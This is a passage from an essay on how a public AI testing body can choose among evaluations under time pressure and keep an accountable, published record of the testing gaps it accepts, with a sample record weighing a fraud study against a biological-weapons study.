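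*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticises the phrase "as far as possible" in a draft of the AI Act, which would have required companies to reduce certain risks to that extent. It argues that the phrase is too indeterminate, and warns that companies might fudge their compliance without a principled reason for where they stopped reducing risks. The joint statement isn't a law, but a testing body could use its phrase "to the extent possible" in the same way to excuse almost any omission.

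The right choice varies from test to test, so a fixed ranking of the principles wouldn't work. It makes more sense to start from the decision the test will inform and ask which compromise would be most likely to change it. For a release decision next week, a timely answer on the worst risk usually matters more than a complete survey. For a yearly report on progress in AI, comparable scores may matter more than the highest score each model can reach.

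Testers should also prefer losses they can make up for later. They can study fraud next month or publish the details of a flaw after it is fixed, but they can't recover logs that nobody saved or test a version of a model that no longer exists. Saving complete records should therefore come before almost any extra test.

The weakness of this approach is that it favours the most urgent decisions. Subjects such as discrimination or long-term dependence on chatbots may be passed over every time, because no minister or developer has to decide about them that week. A testing body can cover some of these subjects with the money it sets aside for risks without a cheap test, and a record of its past choices will show which ones it keeps passing over.

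### Recording what the body gave up

*Declare and Justify* (2024) provides a precedent for such a record. It argues that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that they have considered all the relevant threats and drawn out a model's full abilities. It also argues that AI development should halt if developers can't justify these assumptions adequately. A testing body can state and justify its own compromises in the same way without adopting the proposal to halt development.

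Whoever proposes a compromise should write it down before seeing the results that it could affect. Someone outside the testing team should then accept or reject it. For the 30-day plan with two flags, the record might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did the body give up? | A deep study of fraud before release, although the screen raised a flag |
| What did it gain? | A full study of biological weapons and 8 days for checks and reporting |
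| What else did it consider? | Two half-length studies, or 10 more staff-days |
| Why did it choose this option? | Biological harm could be larger and harder to reverse, and the developer would not delay the launch |
| How does this limit the findings? | The report makes no claim about the most the model could do to help with fraud |
| What protects people meanwhile? | The developer keeps stricter fraud filters in place |
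| Who accepted the decision? | The body's director, by name and with the date |
| When will the body revisit it? | Within 60 days of release |

The record should name whoever accepts the gap in testing, because a technical team shouldn't have to decide alone how much risk the public will bear. If a developer or a minister caused the shortage of time, the record should name them too, but the developer shouldn't be the one who accepts the gap on the public's behalf. The body can publish most of the record with its report and withhold only the details that would help an attacker.

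Staff should write the record only for choices that could change a finding or a decision, and it should take them about an hour. If they had to fill in a form for every change of prompt, they would soon stop taking the forms seriously. For routine tuning, the log of settings that the Network recommends is enough.

Someone should read all the records together once a year. If the team passed over fraud in one test, it was probably short of time that month. If it did so in five tests out of six, the body has in effect decided not to study fraud, and its director should either defend that policy openly or change the budget.
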